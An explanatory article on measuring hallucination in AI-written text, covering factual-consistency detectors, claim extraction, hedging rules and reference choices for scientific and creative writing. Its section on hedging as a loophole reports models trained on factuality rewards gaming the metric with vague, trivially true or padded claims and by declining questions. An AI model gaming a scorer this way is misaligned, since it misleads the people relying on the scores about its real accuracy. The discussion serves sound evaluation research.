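# How to judge hallucination in open-ended scientific and creative writing by AI

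## What hallucination means and how factual-consistency detectors work

In AI research, hallucination is content in machine-written text that is false or unsupported by the material the text should be based on. An invented citation and a wrong date in a news summary are both hallucinations. Researchers took the word from psychology, where it means perceiving something that is not there, and some of them dislike it because it suggests that software perceives things. Language models now write too much for people to check by hand, so researchers have built factual-consistency detectors, which automatically score a text on whether it agrees with a source document or with known facts. Many of these detectors grew out of work on summarizing news.

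A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. To write, it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) explains errors with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model that has processed thousands of pages about Messi puts most of the probability on "footballer". After "John Smith is a", the probability is spread over many professions, but the model still picks one, and the sentence reads just as fluently. The model doesn't look anything up unless someone connects it to a search engine or a document.

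### Faithfulness and factuality

A text can fail on faithfulness, which is agreement with a given source, or on factuality, which is agreement with the real world. *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* (Qi, Gui and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with an article that misprints the title of Taylor Swift's album "1989" as "1988". A summary that repeats "1988" is faithful but not factual, while one that silently corrects it to "1989" is factual but not faithful.

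*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines hallucination in the usual way, as text that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". This definition works for translations and summaries, but less well when a user asks a question without providing a source, and definitions differ for that case. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), for instance, measures hallucination against the model's input and training data and treats factuality separately.

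Researchers also sort hallucinations by their relation to the source. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. In an example from Ji and colleagues, the source gives 2019 as the year the first Ebola vaccine was approved, but the summary gives 2021. An extrinsic hallucination is a statement that the source neither supports nor contradicts. The same source mentions COVID-19 vaccine trials without naming a country, and a summary adds that China has already started some, which may well be true.

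Such additions were mostly false in the summaries that Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) studied in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. Trained annotators compared 500 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries from four systems. Between 73% and 79% of the summaries, depending on the system, contained at least one word that all three annotators marked as hallucinated. Most of these hallucinations were extrinsic, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were false. So a detector that treated every addition as an error would seldom have been wrong in 2020. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) call a summary with a true addition "accurate but inconsistent" and count it as a failure because additions were mostly inaccurate anyway.

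That was true of the summarizers of the time, though, not of additions in general. In the BBC study, the one system pretrained on a large amount of general text already had the highest share of summaries that were unfaithful but true (7.8%, against 2.6% to 5.4% for the others). The shortcut of treating unfaithful content as false becomes less reliable as models gain background knowledge.

### How the detectors work

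In an invented example, the source is a news item: "The library in Harwick reopened on Monday after two years of repairs to its roof. The council paid two thirds of the cost, and a private donor paid the rest." The summary is: "The library in Harwick reopened on Monday after two years of repairs. A private donor paid two thirds of the cost." The source supports the summary's first sentence but contradicts the second, because the donor paid only one third.

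**Word and entity overlap.** The oldest measures count the words or short word sequences that two texts share, usually a machine summary and one that a person wrote, and return a fraction. The fraction can be precision, the share of a text's content that is correct, or recall, the share of the expected content that the text includes. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026) describes a related method that counts only named entities and checks whether those in the summary also occur in the source.

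The Harwick summary gets a perfect score for word overlap with its source. All 21 of its words occur in the news item, as does every pair of neighboring words within its sentences. Both names, Harwick and Monday, are there too. But the summary is wrong about who did what, and counting words does not detect that error. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, point out that negation causes the same problem, because nearly all of a sentence's words still match after "not" is added.

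**Textual entailment.** One sentence entails another if anybody who accepts the first has to accept the second. An entailment model is a classifier that takes two sentences and returns three probabilities: that the first entails the second, that the first contradicts the second, and that it does neither. Laban and colleagues use such a model as a detector by pairing every sentence of the source with every sentence of the summary. For each summary sentence, they keep the highest entailment probability it gets from any source sentence, then average these values.

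For the Harwick summary, plausible values would be 0.98 for the first sentence and 0.03 for the second, which average to about 0.5. The low value also shows which sentence is the problem. If the text isn't split up, the model can miss an unsupported sentence. In an example from Laban and colleagues, the same kind of model read a whole document and a whole summary at once and gave a 0.91 probability that the document entailed the summary, although the summary's last sentence had no support.

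A refined version reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4% on six collections of summaries, which is useful but far from reliable. (Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on good and bad summaries, so guessing gets 50%.) Maynez and colleagues also found that entailment scores correlated better with human judgments of faithfulness than word overlap did (0.43 against 0.20, where 1 would be perfect). However, the basic score uses only the probability of entailment, so a contradiction and a true piece of background both score low.

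Wang and colleagues use question answering to check a summary against its source. They pick out names and noun phrases in the summary and have one model write questions with those phrases as answers. A second model answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source. The score is the average word overlap between the two answers across about 20 questions.

On the Harwick summary, the question "When did the library reopen?" scores 1 because the answer is "Monday" in both the summary and the source. "Who paid two thirds of the cost?" scores 0 because the summary's answer, "a private donor", shares no words with the source's answer, "the council". If those were the only two questions, the summary would score 0.5, and a reader could find the error by looking at the mismatched answers. Because the questions come from the summary, the method measures something like precision.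 If the summary had left out the council altogether, no question would have tested for the omission.

For longer summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail, the scores correlated with human judgments at 0.55, compared with 0.30 for the best overlap measure. For the BBC's one-sentence summaries, which rephrase the article much more freely, the correlation was only 0.17. Maynez and colleagues used their own question-answering method on BBC summaries and found a correlation of 0.04.

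**Atomic claims.** These methods all need a source that the user can supply. A page-long answer to an open question has no such source, and it usually mixes true and false statements. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed the two. Its method therefore breaks a text into atomic facts, short statements that each hold one piece of information. A retrieval program fetches Wikipedia passages for each statement, and a language model uses them to mark it true or false. If a text yields $T$ atomic facts and Wikipedia supports $S$ of them, its score is $S/T$. "A private donor paid two thirds of the cost" would be one such fact, and if it were the only unsupported one among four or five, the score would fall only to 3/4 or 4/5.

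Min and colleagues first did this by hand, on biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which had a search engine, 71.5%. The best automatic version for each system came within two points of the human score, partly because errors in both directions canceled out. Min and colleagues warn that single verdicts are less reliable than the totals.

The score measures only precision, so a model can raise it by writing less. SAFE, a method from 2024, extends the idea to other topics and is paired with a measure that includes recall. *VERISCORE* (2024) says that in SAFE a language model extracts the claims, rewrites each to make sense alone (replacing "he" with a name, for example), and drops the irrelevant ones. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), SAFE then runs web searches for each claim and uses the results to judge whether the claim is supported. To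 measure recall, the evaluator chooses $K$, the number of supported facts a good answer should contain, and computes $\min(1, S/K)$, where $S$ is the number of supported claims in the answer. The final score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. An answer with 30 supported claims out of 40, where $K$ is 64, has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.47 and an F1@K of 0.58.

Newer methods have refined both of these but keep the same scheme, which has many adjustable parts. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of training models to be more factual and found that changing the evidence source, $K$ or the grading model changed the scores more than any of the five training methods did.

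**Agreement between samples.** SelfCheckGPT, the method of Manakul and colleagues, checks an answer without a source. The user runs the prompt that produced the answer 20 more times, with some randomness. In one version, a language model then judges, yes or no, whether each new answer supports each sentence of the original. A sentence's score is the fraction of new answers that don't support it, so 0.9 means that 18 of the 20 didn't. The reasoning, as in the Messi and John Smith example, is that the samples should agree where the training text was plentiful and differ where the model was filling a gap.

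GPT-3 wrote the 238 test passages, which covered people and other subjects with Wikipedia articles, and human annotators labeled them sentence by sentence. Where two annotators labeled the same sentences, their agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), was 0.595 with three labels (accurate, slightly inaccurate, badly inaccurate) and 0.748 with two. So the human labels are somewhat noisy even for encyclopedia entries.

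Researchers still use the method as a baseline, for example in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026). The method fails when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. *SAC3* (2023) addresses this by also rewording the question and asking a second model. In one example, the second model correctly answers that 3691 is prime, and the disagreement reveals the first model's error.

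The most flexible detector is a **model judge**, a language model instructed to grade text. It receives the text, a task description, the grading criteria and sometimes a source, and it returns a verdict, a number, or the text with suspect passages tagged. Most of the methods above now use a small judge for some step, such as the yes-or-no check in SelfCheckGPT.

An AI judge's estimate of factual support is much closer to that of human checkers when the judge is given a source, at least for the older models that Min and colleagues tried. Human checkers found support for 42.5% of the facts in biographies written by InstructGPT. ChatGPT rated 82.1% as supported when it saw only the statements, and 47.6% when it was also given passages from Wikipedia. Qi and colleagues describe the danger of judging without a source as circular verification, in which one model's hallucination is used to confirm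 another's.

### The tasks behind the detectors

Nearly all of this work uses a narrow range of writing. Of the 16 task-specific datasets that Qi and colleagues list, 12 consist of summaries, and all six datasets in Laban and colleagues' benchmark come from CNN, the Daily Mail or the BBC. The more general datasets rely heavily on short-answer questions. The survey's overview of newer methods includes story generation and hypothesis generation, but the detectors were developed on other tasks.

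Factual-consistency detectors suit the tasks they were built for because a single source settles what is correct in each case, and the text should add nothing to that source. For a summary the source is the article, and for a quiz question it is the known answer. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they contain specific statements that are not a matter of opinion, and because Wikipedia covers people well and rarely contradicts itself. Their formula assumes that the facts are not open to debate and that the source is consistent. It also gives every fact equal weight, and they write that it does not apply where facts are "more nuanced, open-ended, and debatable".

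The rule against additions causes problems even in news. Maynez and colleagues had annotators check journalists' summaries as well as mach, ine-written ones, and 76.9% of the journalists' summaries contained hallucinations by the same definition, about the same share as the mach­ines'. The journalists knew things that the article left out. For example, an article might mention Barack Obama and the office of president without connecting them, while its summary begins "President Obama". Wang and colleagues had the same problem with BBC articles, so they put the journalist's opening sentence back into the source before checking anything against it. Maynez and colleagues would accept additions that are true and improve the summary, but they concede that the field has no consensus on this.

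Researchers tolerate more hallucination as tasks become more open-ended. Ji and colleagues report greater tolerance in conversation, where a reply should also be engaging, and Maynez and colleagues remark that open-ended generation "requires the model to hallucinate text". Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, try to distinguish creativity from hallucination because creativity is deliberate and need not violate accuracy, though they admit a gray zone. Deliberateness is little help to a detector, whose only input is text. Entailment is also a poor test here, since a hypothesis that existing papers already entailed would hardly be worth proposing, and a short story has no source article to entail it. It is therefore unclear what should count as an error when the task is to add something new.

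## Which statements in a text can be checked

Anyone who wants to count the errors in a text that is meant to add something new first has to decide which of its sentences could be errors at all. A checkable claim is a statement that the text puts forward as true and that evidence could confirm or refute. In an invented research proposal, fewer than half of the sentences qualify:

1. An octopus has eight arms.
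2. Most of its neurons are in those arms.
3. Its suckers can taste as well as touch.
4. The common octopus lives for about twenty years.
5. Each arm stores its own memories of what it has touched.
6. An arm that has learned a texture will still recognize it a week later.
7. The arms are like a jazz band playing without a conductor.
8. The brain is more like the band's manager.
9. We will train twelve octopuses to tell rough tiles from smooth ones with one arm.
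10. We will then test the other seven arms.

The first four statements are checkable claims. Number 4 is false (the common octopus lives for a year or two), but false claims can be checked too. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, add that a statement should be specific enough for a fact-checker to know what evidence to look for.

Numbers 5 and 6 are conjectures that the proposal presents as worth testing, and nobody has the evidence yet. If number 5 began with "Experiments have shown that", it would be a checkable claim. Numbers 7 and 8 are analogies, which no reader takes literally. Numbers 9 and 10 are plans, and nothing has happened yet that could make them false. An opinion, such as "this is the most exciting question in zoology", isn't a checkable claim because no evidence would settle it. Nor is a sentence in a story,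 because its author isn't presenting it as a fact about the real world.

Many sentences mix subjective and verifiable content. The usual rule, stated in *ElementCheck*, is to remove the subjective part and keep the verifiable clause. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of an explosion that can spin a neutron star to "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second. Their method removes "mind blowing" and keeps the number.

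### Three hard cases

It is best to treat a hedged finding, such as "Aspirin may lower the risk of bowel cancer", as a checkable claim about the state of the research. Readers of a medical article take it to mean that some evidence suggests aspirin lowers the risk, and a checker can look for that evidence. Read literally, the sentence means only that the effect is possible, which is almost impossible to refute.

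A conditional prediction, such as "if the water warms by two degrees, the octopuses will die younger", is a claim that two events are linked, not that either will happen. A checker can look up the link if it is already established, but if it concerns an experiment that nobody has run, the prediction is a conjecture.

Then there is the real date inside a novel: "On 15 April 1912, as the Titanic went down, Clara lit a cigarette." Evidence confirms the date, so the sentence passes half of the definition. It usually fails the other half, because a novelist who moved the sinking to May might have done so on purpose. An author's note promising historical accuracy would change that. (What is true within the story's own world is a separate matter.)

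### VeriScore

FActScore and SAFE, which check a text claim by claim, make none of these distinctions and extract everything. Song, Kim and Iyyer objected to this in *VERISCORE*, the 2024 paper that introduced a method of the same name, mainly because unverifiable sentences then count against the writer. SAFE extracted, for example, "I am 1000% better" and "My grandpa assembled a TV", which no search engine can confirm or refute. It also turned one remark about Longwood House into four overlapping claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best, and that it is one of the best in the world.

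Some statements also lose their main claim when a method splits them. One of the paper's examples is the statement that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship solidified his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A checker could confirm both the victory and the reputation without confirming that the victory solidified the reputation.

VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which "describe a single event or state with all necessary modifiers". The modifiers, such as a time or a place, should make clear which real things the claim is about. "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." counts as one claim, although any part of it could be wrong. Song and colleagues call this a working definition and admit that they can't say whether a sentence about karate describes one state or several events and states. To extract the claims, a language model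 reads each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after it. The model is instructed to ignore advice, opinions and fictional stories.

Song and colleagues tested the extraction step by running SAFE and VeriScore on 120 texts, 15 from each of eight collections. For each text, three raters chose the list of claims with more verifiable and less unverifiable content. In 360 judgements, the raters preferred SAFE's list 26 times, and in 19 of those they found the choice hard. All three agreed on 99 of the 120 texts (kappa 0.77). The question favored VeriScore, which was built to leave out unverifiable content. The comparison also left out SAFE's final step, which removes irrelevant claims. In a small check by Song and colleagues, that step removed 11% of 211 claims, but more than half of the removed claims were relevant, so including it would probably not have reversed the result.

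The number of checkable claims per sentence varies widely with the kind of writing. In GPT-4's answers, VeriScore found 2.31 verifiable claims per sentence in continuations of non-fiction books, 2.08 in biographies, 0.92 in a mixed collection of chats, and 0.03 in creative stories. The stories averaged 34 sentences, or about one verifiable claim per story.

These figures partly reflect how strict VeriScore is. Metropolitansky and Larson had annotators label 6,490 sentences from answers by Microsoft's Copilot. VeriScore extracted something from only 67.8% of the sentences that contained a factual claim, and it captured 56.1% of the individual pieces of verifiable information. SAFE found a claim in 99.5% of the sentences that had one, but also in over 93% of those that had none. Both comparisons come from a paper proposing a rival method, Claimify, which did better than either. The annotators'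 agreement, on a scale much like kappa, was 0.44 in the first round and reached 0.72 only after two rounds of discussion.

### When "inconclusive" counts as false

After extraction, VeriScore runs a web search for each claim, and a language model compares the claim with up to ten results. Song and colleagues had annotators do this comparison by hand for 320 claims:

| Verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
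| Supported | 176 | 55% |
| Contradicted | 9 | 2.8% |
| Inconclusive | 135 | 42% |

Because contradictions were rare, the automatic version merges the last two rows into one label, "unsupported". Of the 144 claims in this sample that would get that label, the evidence contradicted 9.

Information about most of the others was hard to find. Song and colleagues investigated 15 inconclusive claims further. Two were too vague to check, including one about archaeologists who unearthed Roman weapons near the Colosseum "on a sweltering summer afternoon". The full text of a web page confirmed one. Extra searches on the remaining 12 found only one weak contradiction.

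Giving unsupported and false claims the same label makes the method nearly useless for a text that says something new, because a new finding has no search results to support it. The supported claims that Song and colleagues examined resembled encyclopedia entries, while the unsupported ones often connected things that no search result mentioned together. One unsupported claim was that Japanese people knew tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, and nobody found evidence against it. Hypotheses also join known things in new ways, so the score partly measures how often other people have already written the same thing.

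More recent evidence also suggests that, even for ordinary factual writing, VeriScore's "supported" verdicts are much more reliable than its "unsupported" ones. Amatya and colleagues had two annotators label 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the annotators agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, even with unsettled claims counted as correct rejections.

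Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FactBench*, keep the two verdicts apart. Their method sorts the content of an answer into types (facts, claims, instructions, questions, disclaimers and so on) and checks only the first two. By "claim" they mean a statement that depends on context, such as that the difference in memory bandwidth between two graphics cards is "relatively small". Each checked unit is then supported, unsupported or undecidable. With $V$ checked units, of which $U$ are unsupported and $D$ undecidable, the hallucination score is

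$$H = \frac{U + 0.5\,D}{\sqrt{V}}$$

and higher is worse. An answer with 16 checked units, 2 of them unsupported and 4 undecidable, scores 1. If undecidable units counted in full, it would score 1.5.

A score that penalizes undecidable statements half as much as unsupported ones helps, but a proposal full of untested ideas would still score badly if those ideas reached the checking step. The model rankings in FactBench don't use this score. They use the share of supported units, which counts undecidable units as failures. On the hardest prompts, Llama 3.1 405B scored slightly below the smaller 70B version (68.6% against 70.1%), although its answers had a lower share of unsupported units. It used more words like "solid" and "well-known", which made more of its statements undecidable.

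The human labels also can't be used to measure how well the third label works, because the annotators had only two options, "factual" and "other", the second of which covered both refuted and unsettled statements. Their agreement was moderate both on this choice (kappa 0.57) and on whether a unit was checkable and self-contained (0.53).

The opposite policy is to penalize only contradictions. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, trained models with a reward of 1 if an answer contradicted none of the retrieved documents and 0 if it contradicted any. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the share of incorrect claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. In biographies, the model made fewer than half as many claims as before, but almost as many correct ones (8.6 per answer instead of 8.8). Under this rule, the octopus proposal would fail because of its fourth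 sentence, but its conjectures would not be penalized. The drawback is that invented details would also go unpenalized if no document mentions them.

### Rules for hedges and hypotheses

Only statements that the extraction step keeps are labeled, and recent methods disagree about which statements to keep. Metropolitansky and Larson's method would drop "Drug X could slow memory loss" as speculation, since it dropped "This could revolutionize transplantation" because of the word "could". *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) also excludes speculation, unless the text attributes it to someone. "Dr. Lee predicts that drug X will slow memory loss" counts as checkable, but the check covers only whether Lee predicted it, so a writer could turn almost any speculation into a supported claim by quoting someone who made it.

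Chen and colleagues tell their extraction model to keep the factual association in statements hedged with words like "may be" and "could be", as long as documentation or reputable users report it. *VeriFact* (2025), a method for checking clinical text against a patient's health records, goes further and accepts any single assertion, including "a hypothesis posed by the text". That makes sense in a clinical note, where a suspected diagnosis can affect treatment.

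*SciLens* (2026), which checks scientific claims, has a rule that suits research writing better than any of these. It splits a claim into central empirical parts, such as numbers and rankings, and background parts, such as mechanisms and motivations. The central parts need evidence, while a background part counts against the claim only if the evidence contradicts it. For example, a table can show that a method ranks first without showing why, and a paper that explains the ranking shouldn't fail just because the table doesn't support the explanation. The rule wouldn't cover a proposal whose main point is the explanation, though.

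### Hedging as a loophole

The octopus proposal's score depends heavily on which statements are checked. If a method checks all ten and finds no support for the conjectures, analogies and plans, the proposal scores 3/10. If it checks only the four factual statements, the score is 3/4, which is much fairer. If the writer then changes number 4 to "The common octopus may live for about twenty years", an extractor that drops hedged sentences leaves three claims, all true, and the score rises to 3/3, although readers will still get the wrong idea of how long an octopus lives.

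The main objection to filtering is that it rewards vague and hedged writing. This objection also applies to specificity rules. *NewsBench* (2026), for instance, discards claims too vague to verify independently, so a writer can keep a risky statement from being scored by making it less specific.

There is good evidence that models can raise their factual precision by being vague. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) showed that models trained to write obvious or repetitive statements could reach over 80% factual precision while conveying almost no information. When Chen and colleagues used VeriScore as a training reward, the share of incorrect claims fell, but the model shifted toward general, trivially true statements. Its win rate on a test of overall answer quality dropped from 54.7% to 42.2%.

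The closest evidence on hedging comes from short questions, where declining to answer is the equivalent of hedging. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) notes that scoring only the attempted questions "incentivizes hedging", while scoring by plain accuracy makes guessing the best strategy. One of the training methods that Amatya and colleagues tested raised accuracy on attempted questions from 18.1% to 21.5%, but only because the model declined more questions, and the total number of correct answers did not rise.

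One reply is to keep the hedge as part of the claim. The checker then looks for respectable evidence that an octopus may live for twenty years, finds none, and the score returns to 3/4. Keeping the hedge is important because if the extractor turned "aspirin may lower the risk" into "aspirin lowers the risk", a careful writer would be marked down for a claim they didn't make. The rule that Chen and colleagues use keeps a hedged statement only if somebody has reported the association, so a possibility that the model made up entirely would count as pure speculation and go unchecked. The extractor would also need to know what the literature contains before checking begins.

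A second reply is to ask how confident the writer is and score that. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, train a model to attach a number between 0 and 1 to every claim. Such numbers can be graded with the Brier score, the average of $(p - z)^2$, where $p$ is the stated confidence and $z$ is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for an incorrect one. Lower is better. The false claim about the octopus's lifespan scores 0.81 if stated with a confidence of 0.9, and 0.25 at 0.5. But hedging on a true claim is now penalized, because it also scores 0.25 at 0.5, compared with 0.01 at 0.9.

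This seems the most principled of the replies, although models aren't yet very good at it. A useful measure is the probability that a randomly chosen correct claim has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Liu and Wang raised it from 0.54 to 0.67 on FactBench prompts, but on biographies it fell slightly. The method also requires $z$, which nobody knows for a conjecture that hasn't yet been tested by experiment.

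The remaining option is to require a minimum number of claims, so that a writer can't hedge everything. F1@K, which VeriScore adopts from SAFE, is meant to do this. It combines precision with a recall of $\min(1, S/K)$, where $S$ is the number of supported claims, so a text with no supported claims scores 0. VeriScore sets $K$ to the median number of claims that all the tested models produced for that kind of task.

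With $K = 4$, the original octopus proposal scores 0.75. If the writer hedges three of the four factual statements and leaves one true one, precision is perfect but the score falls to 0.4, as it should. Hedging only the false statement raises the score to 0.86, because precision becomes perfect and recall, which counts supported claims, stays the same. The formula therefore discourages blanket hedging but still rewards a writer who hedges only false statements.

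Setting a minimum number of claims does catch extremely short answers. In the comparison by Amatya and colleagues, one training method produced a model that wrote one-sentence biographies. With irrelevant claims removed, these had the highest precision (0.37, against 0.28 for the untrained model) but an F1@K of 0.04, against 0.33. However, a minimum also encourages padding. For the methods that produced long biographies, between 178 and 223 of 490 contained claims that were true but irrelevant to the prompt. The minimum, $K$, is also somewhat arbitrary, since computing it from a different group of models changed the scores of identical answers by more than 0.1.

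The formula doesn't work for stories. Song and colleagues left creative writing out of their main ranking because it isn't fact-seeking, and they consider its factual content less of a concern. With about one checkable claim per story, the median $K$ would be close to 1, or even 0, which would leave $S/K$ undefined. A good story with no checkable claims scores 0, the same as a biography in which every statement is false. With $K = 1$, correctly stating the date the Titanic sank would raise that story's score to perfect.

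## What a statement should be checked against

To check a claim, an evaluator needs a reference, which is the standard of truth for the task, such as a document, the scientific literature, an experiment or a story's own world. The choice of reference is obvious for a summary but not for an essay, a hypothesis or a novel, so two evaluators can choose different references and reach opposite verdicts on the same sentence without either making a mistake.

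### Texts that express an input

Van Deemter's *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (2024) starts with the simplest kind of writing program, one that turns data into sentences. In his example, the data describe a restaurant that serves Italian food at low prices. He asks whether the data entail the text and whether the text entails the data. If neither entails the other, he also asks whether they contradict each other.

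| Text | Do the data entail the text? | Does the text entail the data? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An affordable Italian restaurant | Yes | Yes | Good match |
| An Italian restaurant | Yes | No | Too weak |
| An affordable veggie Italian restaurant | No | Yes | Too strong |
| A veggie restaurant | No | No | Independent |
| An affordable Norwegian restaurant | No | No | Contradiction |

If the data describe an affordable Italian restaurant, "an affordable veggie Italian restaurant" and "a veggie restaurant" are both extrinsic hallucinations under the usual division into intrinsic and extrinsic, because the data neither support nor contradict them. But the second also leaves out the cuisine and the price. The division doesn't cover omissions, such as the missing price in "an Italian restaurant".

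Even for such simple texts, the scheme has gaps. Logic doesn't account for topic, so the scheme puts "The cat is on the mat" in the same class as "a veggie restaurant". The scheme can also misjudge figures of speech. If a weather report describes a sunny day as "wall-to-wall sunshine", a checker that interprets the phrase literally will classify it as a hallucination. Van Deemter thinks the checker should work out what the metaphor means and accept it.

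He met a harder case in a pilot study of advertisements, some of which contained lines like "This place has an amazing atmosphere". The data didn't support such lines, but he encouraged the annotators to accept them because a customer would struggle to prove them false in court. He admits that this is a different test, because the annotators were now judging whether the text was likely to be true in the real world rather than whether it followed from the data.

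Only half of the scheme applies to summaries, because the article should entail the summary but the summary needn't entail the whole article. The scheme doesn't work for essays and open questions, because there is no input that the text is meant to express. The prompt "Write an essay about river pollution" entails almost nothing that a good essay would contain. Treating all of the model's training data as the input doesn't help, because those data contradict each other. In classical logic a contradiction entails everything, so every possible essay would pass.

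A checker can still ask whether an essay contradicts itself. Van Deemter writes that somebody must also decide whether the essay is true and informative enough, and he doubts that anyone can do this objectively for a political essay. He also points out that a text can mislead without containing anything false. A man who boasts about his permanent job at a company without mentioning that it is nearly bankrupt has told a half-truth. Checking each of his claims won't reveal this, whatever they are checked against.

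### A reference for every task

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, posted December 2025, revised June 2026) responds to this problem by requiring evaluators to state what reference they check statements against. In its opening example, a model is given the passage "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asked where Holmes lives. The model answers that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general questions might call it correct.

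Their definition has four parts:

- The **reference world**, $W$, is what counts as true for the task. It can be a document, a database, the current state of a web page or the rules and position in a chess game.
- The **view function**, $V$, picks out the part of that world that the model can see.
- The **conflict policy**, $P$, says which source wins when sources disagree.
- The **truth function**, $T_{W,P}(x,c)$, takes the model's input $x$ and a claim $c$, and returns true, false or unknown.

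If $C(y)$ is the set of claims in a text $y$, the text hallucinates if and only if

$$\exists\, c \in C(y) \text{ such that } T_{W,P}(x,c) = \text{false}.$$

An answer is a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false according to the reference. In the Holmes case, the model's answer is a hallucination if the passage is the reference and overrides everything else, but correct if the real world is the reference.

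The view is more useful for explaining an error than for identifying it. In another of their examples, a model with no documents names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. Jon Fosse won, so the answer is a hallucination even though the model couldn't look up the winner.

Under this definition, the same sentence can count as a hallucination in one kind of writing but not in another. An invented example is "The enzyme blocks the receptor, as Ruiz showed in 2019," which makes one claim about the enzyme and another about Ruiz. In this example, Ruiz's 2019 paper reports an 80% drop in the receptor's activity in mouse cells, and nobody has tested whether a higher dose would block the receptor completely.

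| Task | Reference | View | Conflict policy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literature review | Published papers | Search results | Ruiz's paper overrides other papers' descriptions of it | Enzyme: unknown. Ruiz: false. Hallucination |
| Hypothesis | Published papers for past results, a planned experiment for the rest | Published papers only | Experimental results override predictions | Enzyme: unknown. Ruiz: false. Hallucination |
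| Science story for lay readers | Published findings, in as much detail as lay readers need | Ruiz's paper and a press release | The paper overrides the press release | Both true, if an 80% drop counts as blocking. No hallucination |
| Novel | The story's own world, where Ruiz did the experiment in chapter 2 | The chapters so far | The story overrides the real world | Both true. No hallucination |

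The hypothesis fails only because of its citation. If the writer deletes "as Ruiz showed in 2019", the sentence passes, because nobody can know whether the rest is true until someone runs the experiment. The verdict on the lay story depends on how much simplification the evaluator allows. The conflict policy can't settle that, because the paper and the press release might agree about the 80%.

### When nobody knows

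Deleting the citation would also stop the sentence in the literature review from counting as an error, which seems wrong. A reader of a review would take "The enzyme blocks the receptor" as an established result, when nobody has tested it. Liu and colleagues' choice not to count unknown claims as errors is both the most attractive feature of their definition for open-ended writing and its biggest weakness.

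Penalizing only contradictions allows a hypothesis to say something new. VeriScore has the opposite policy, and so does the program in *ANAH-v2* (2024), which classifies sentences as contradictory, unverifiable, free of hallucination, or free of facts. It counts both contradictory and unverifiable sentences as hallucinations. The program can also choose the answer with the lowest share of such sentences from several responses to the same prompt. If the prompt asked for a hypothesis, this would tend to select the answer that went least beyond what people already know.

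The choice of policy greatly affects how many statements count as hallucinations. For *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024) had people mark hallucinations in text written by models. Of the errors they marked, 40.3% were unverifiable statements and 20.2% were subjective ones. Most of these wouldn't count under the definition by Liu and colleagues, because unverifiable claims are unknown and opinions usually aren't claims.

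Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, use a mathematical framework by Kalai and Vempala that has no "unknown" category and counts everything outside the reference as a hallucination. The facts in this framework are all the statements that can occur in the source of the training data, such as Wikipedia. A model trained on a sample from Wikipedia therefore hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true.

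Das and Srivastava define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it produces a statement missing from its training data. A model that hallucinates must innovate, since the training data contain only facts. The converse needs two assumptions: facts are rare among all possible statements, and every unseen statement is equally likely to be a fact. If there are at most $K$ facts and $N$ unseen statements, each unseen statement has at most a $K/N$ chance of being a fact, so

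$$\text{expected hallucination rate} \geq \left(1 - \frac{K}{N}\right) \times \text{innovation rate}.$$

If there were a million facts and a billion unseen statements, then on average at least 99.9% of what the model adds would be hallucination. Das and Srivastava call innovation and hallucination "two sides of the same coin".

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the model can't tell true unseen statements from false ones. But a model that has learned arithmetic can correctly add two long numbers that never appeared together in its training data, and a good scientist's guesses are better than random. So the theorem doesn't show that new ideas are nearly always wrong, though it does show that absence from the source is a poor test for text that should be new.

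Accepting unknown claims lets invented details pass, as does penalizing only contradictions. If the science story added that Ruiz had the idea on a delayed train to Lyon, the claim would count as unknown and be accepted, though a newspaper editor would call it a fabrication.

The line between unknown and false isn't always clear, either. In another example from Liu and colleagues, a user asks for the capital of Freedonia, and the model retrieves an article explaining that Freedonia is a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film and has no real capital. The model still answers that the capital is Freedstadt, on the eastern coast, and that the country has two million people. Liu and colleagues label the capital and its location false but the population unknown, because nobody knows the population in the fictional world. These labels use the real world as the reference for the capital but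 the film's world for the population. If the real world were the reference throughout, the population claim would also be false, because Freedonia has no population.

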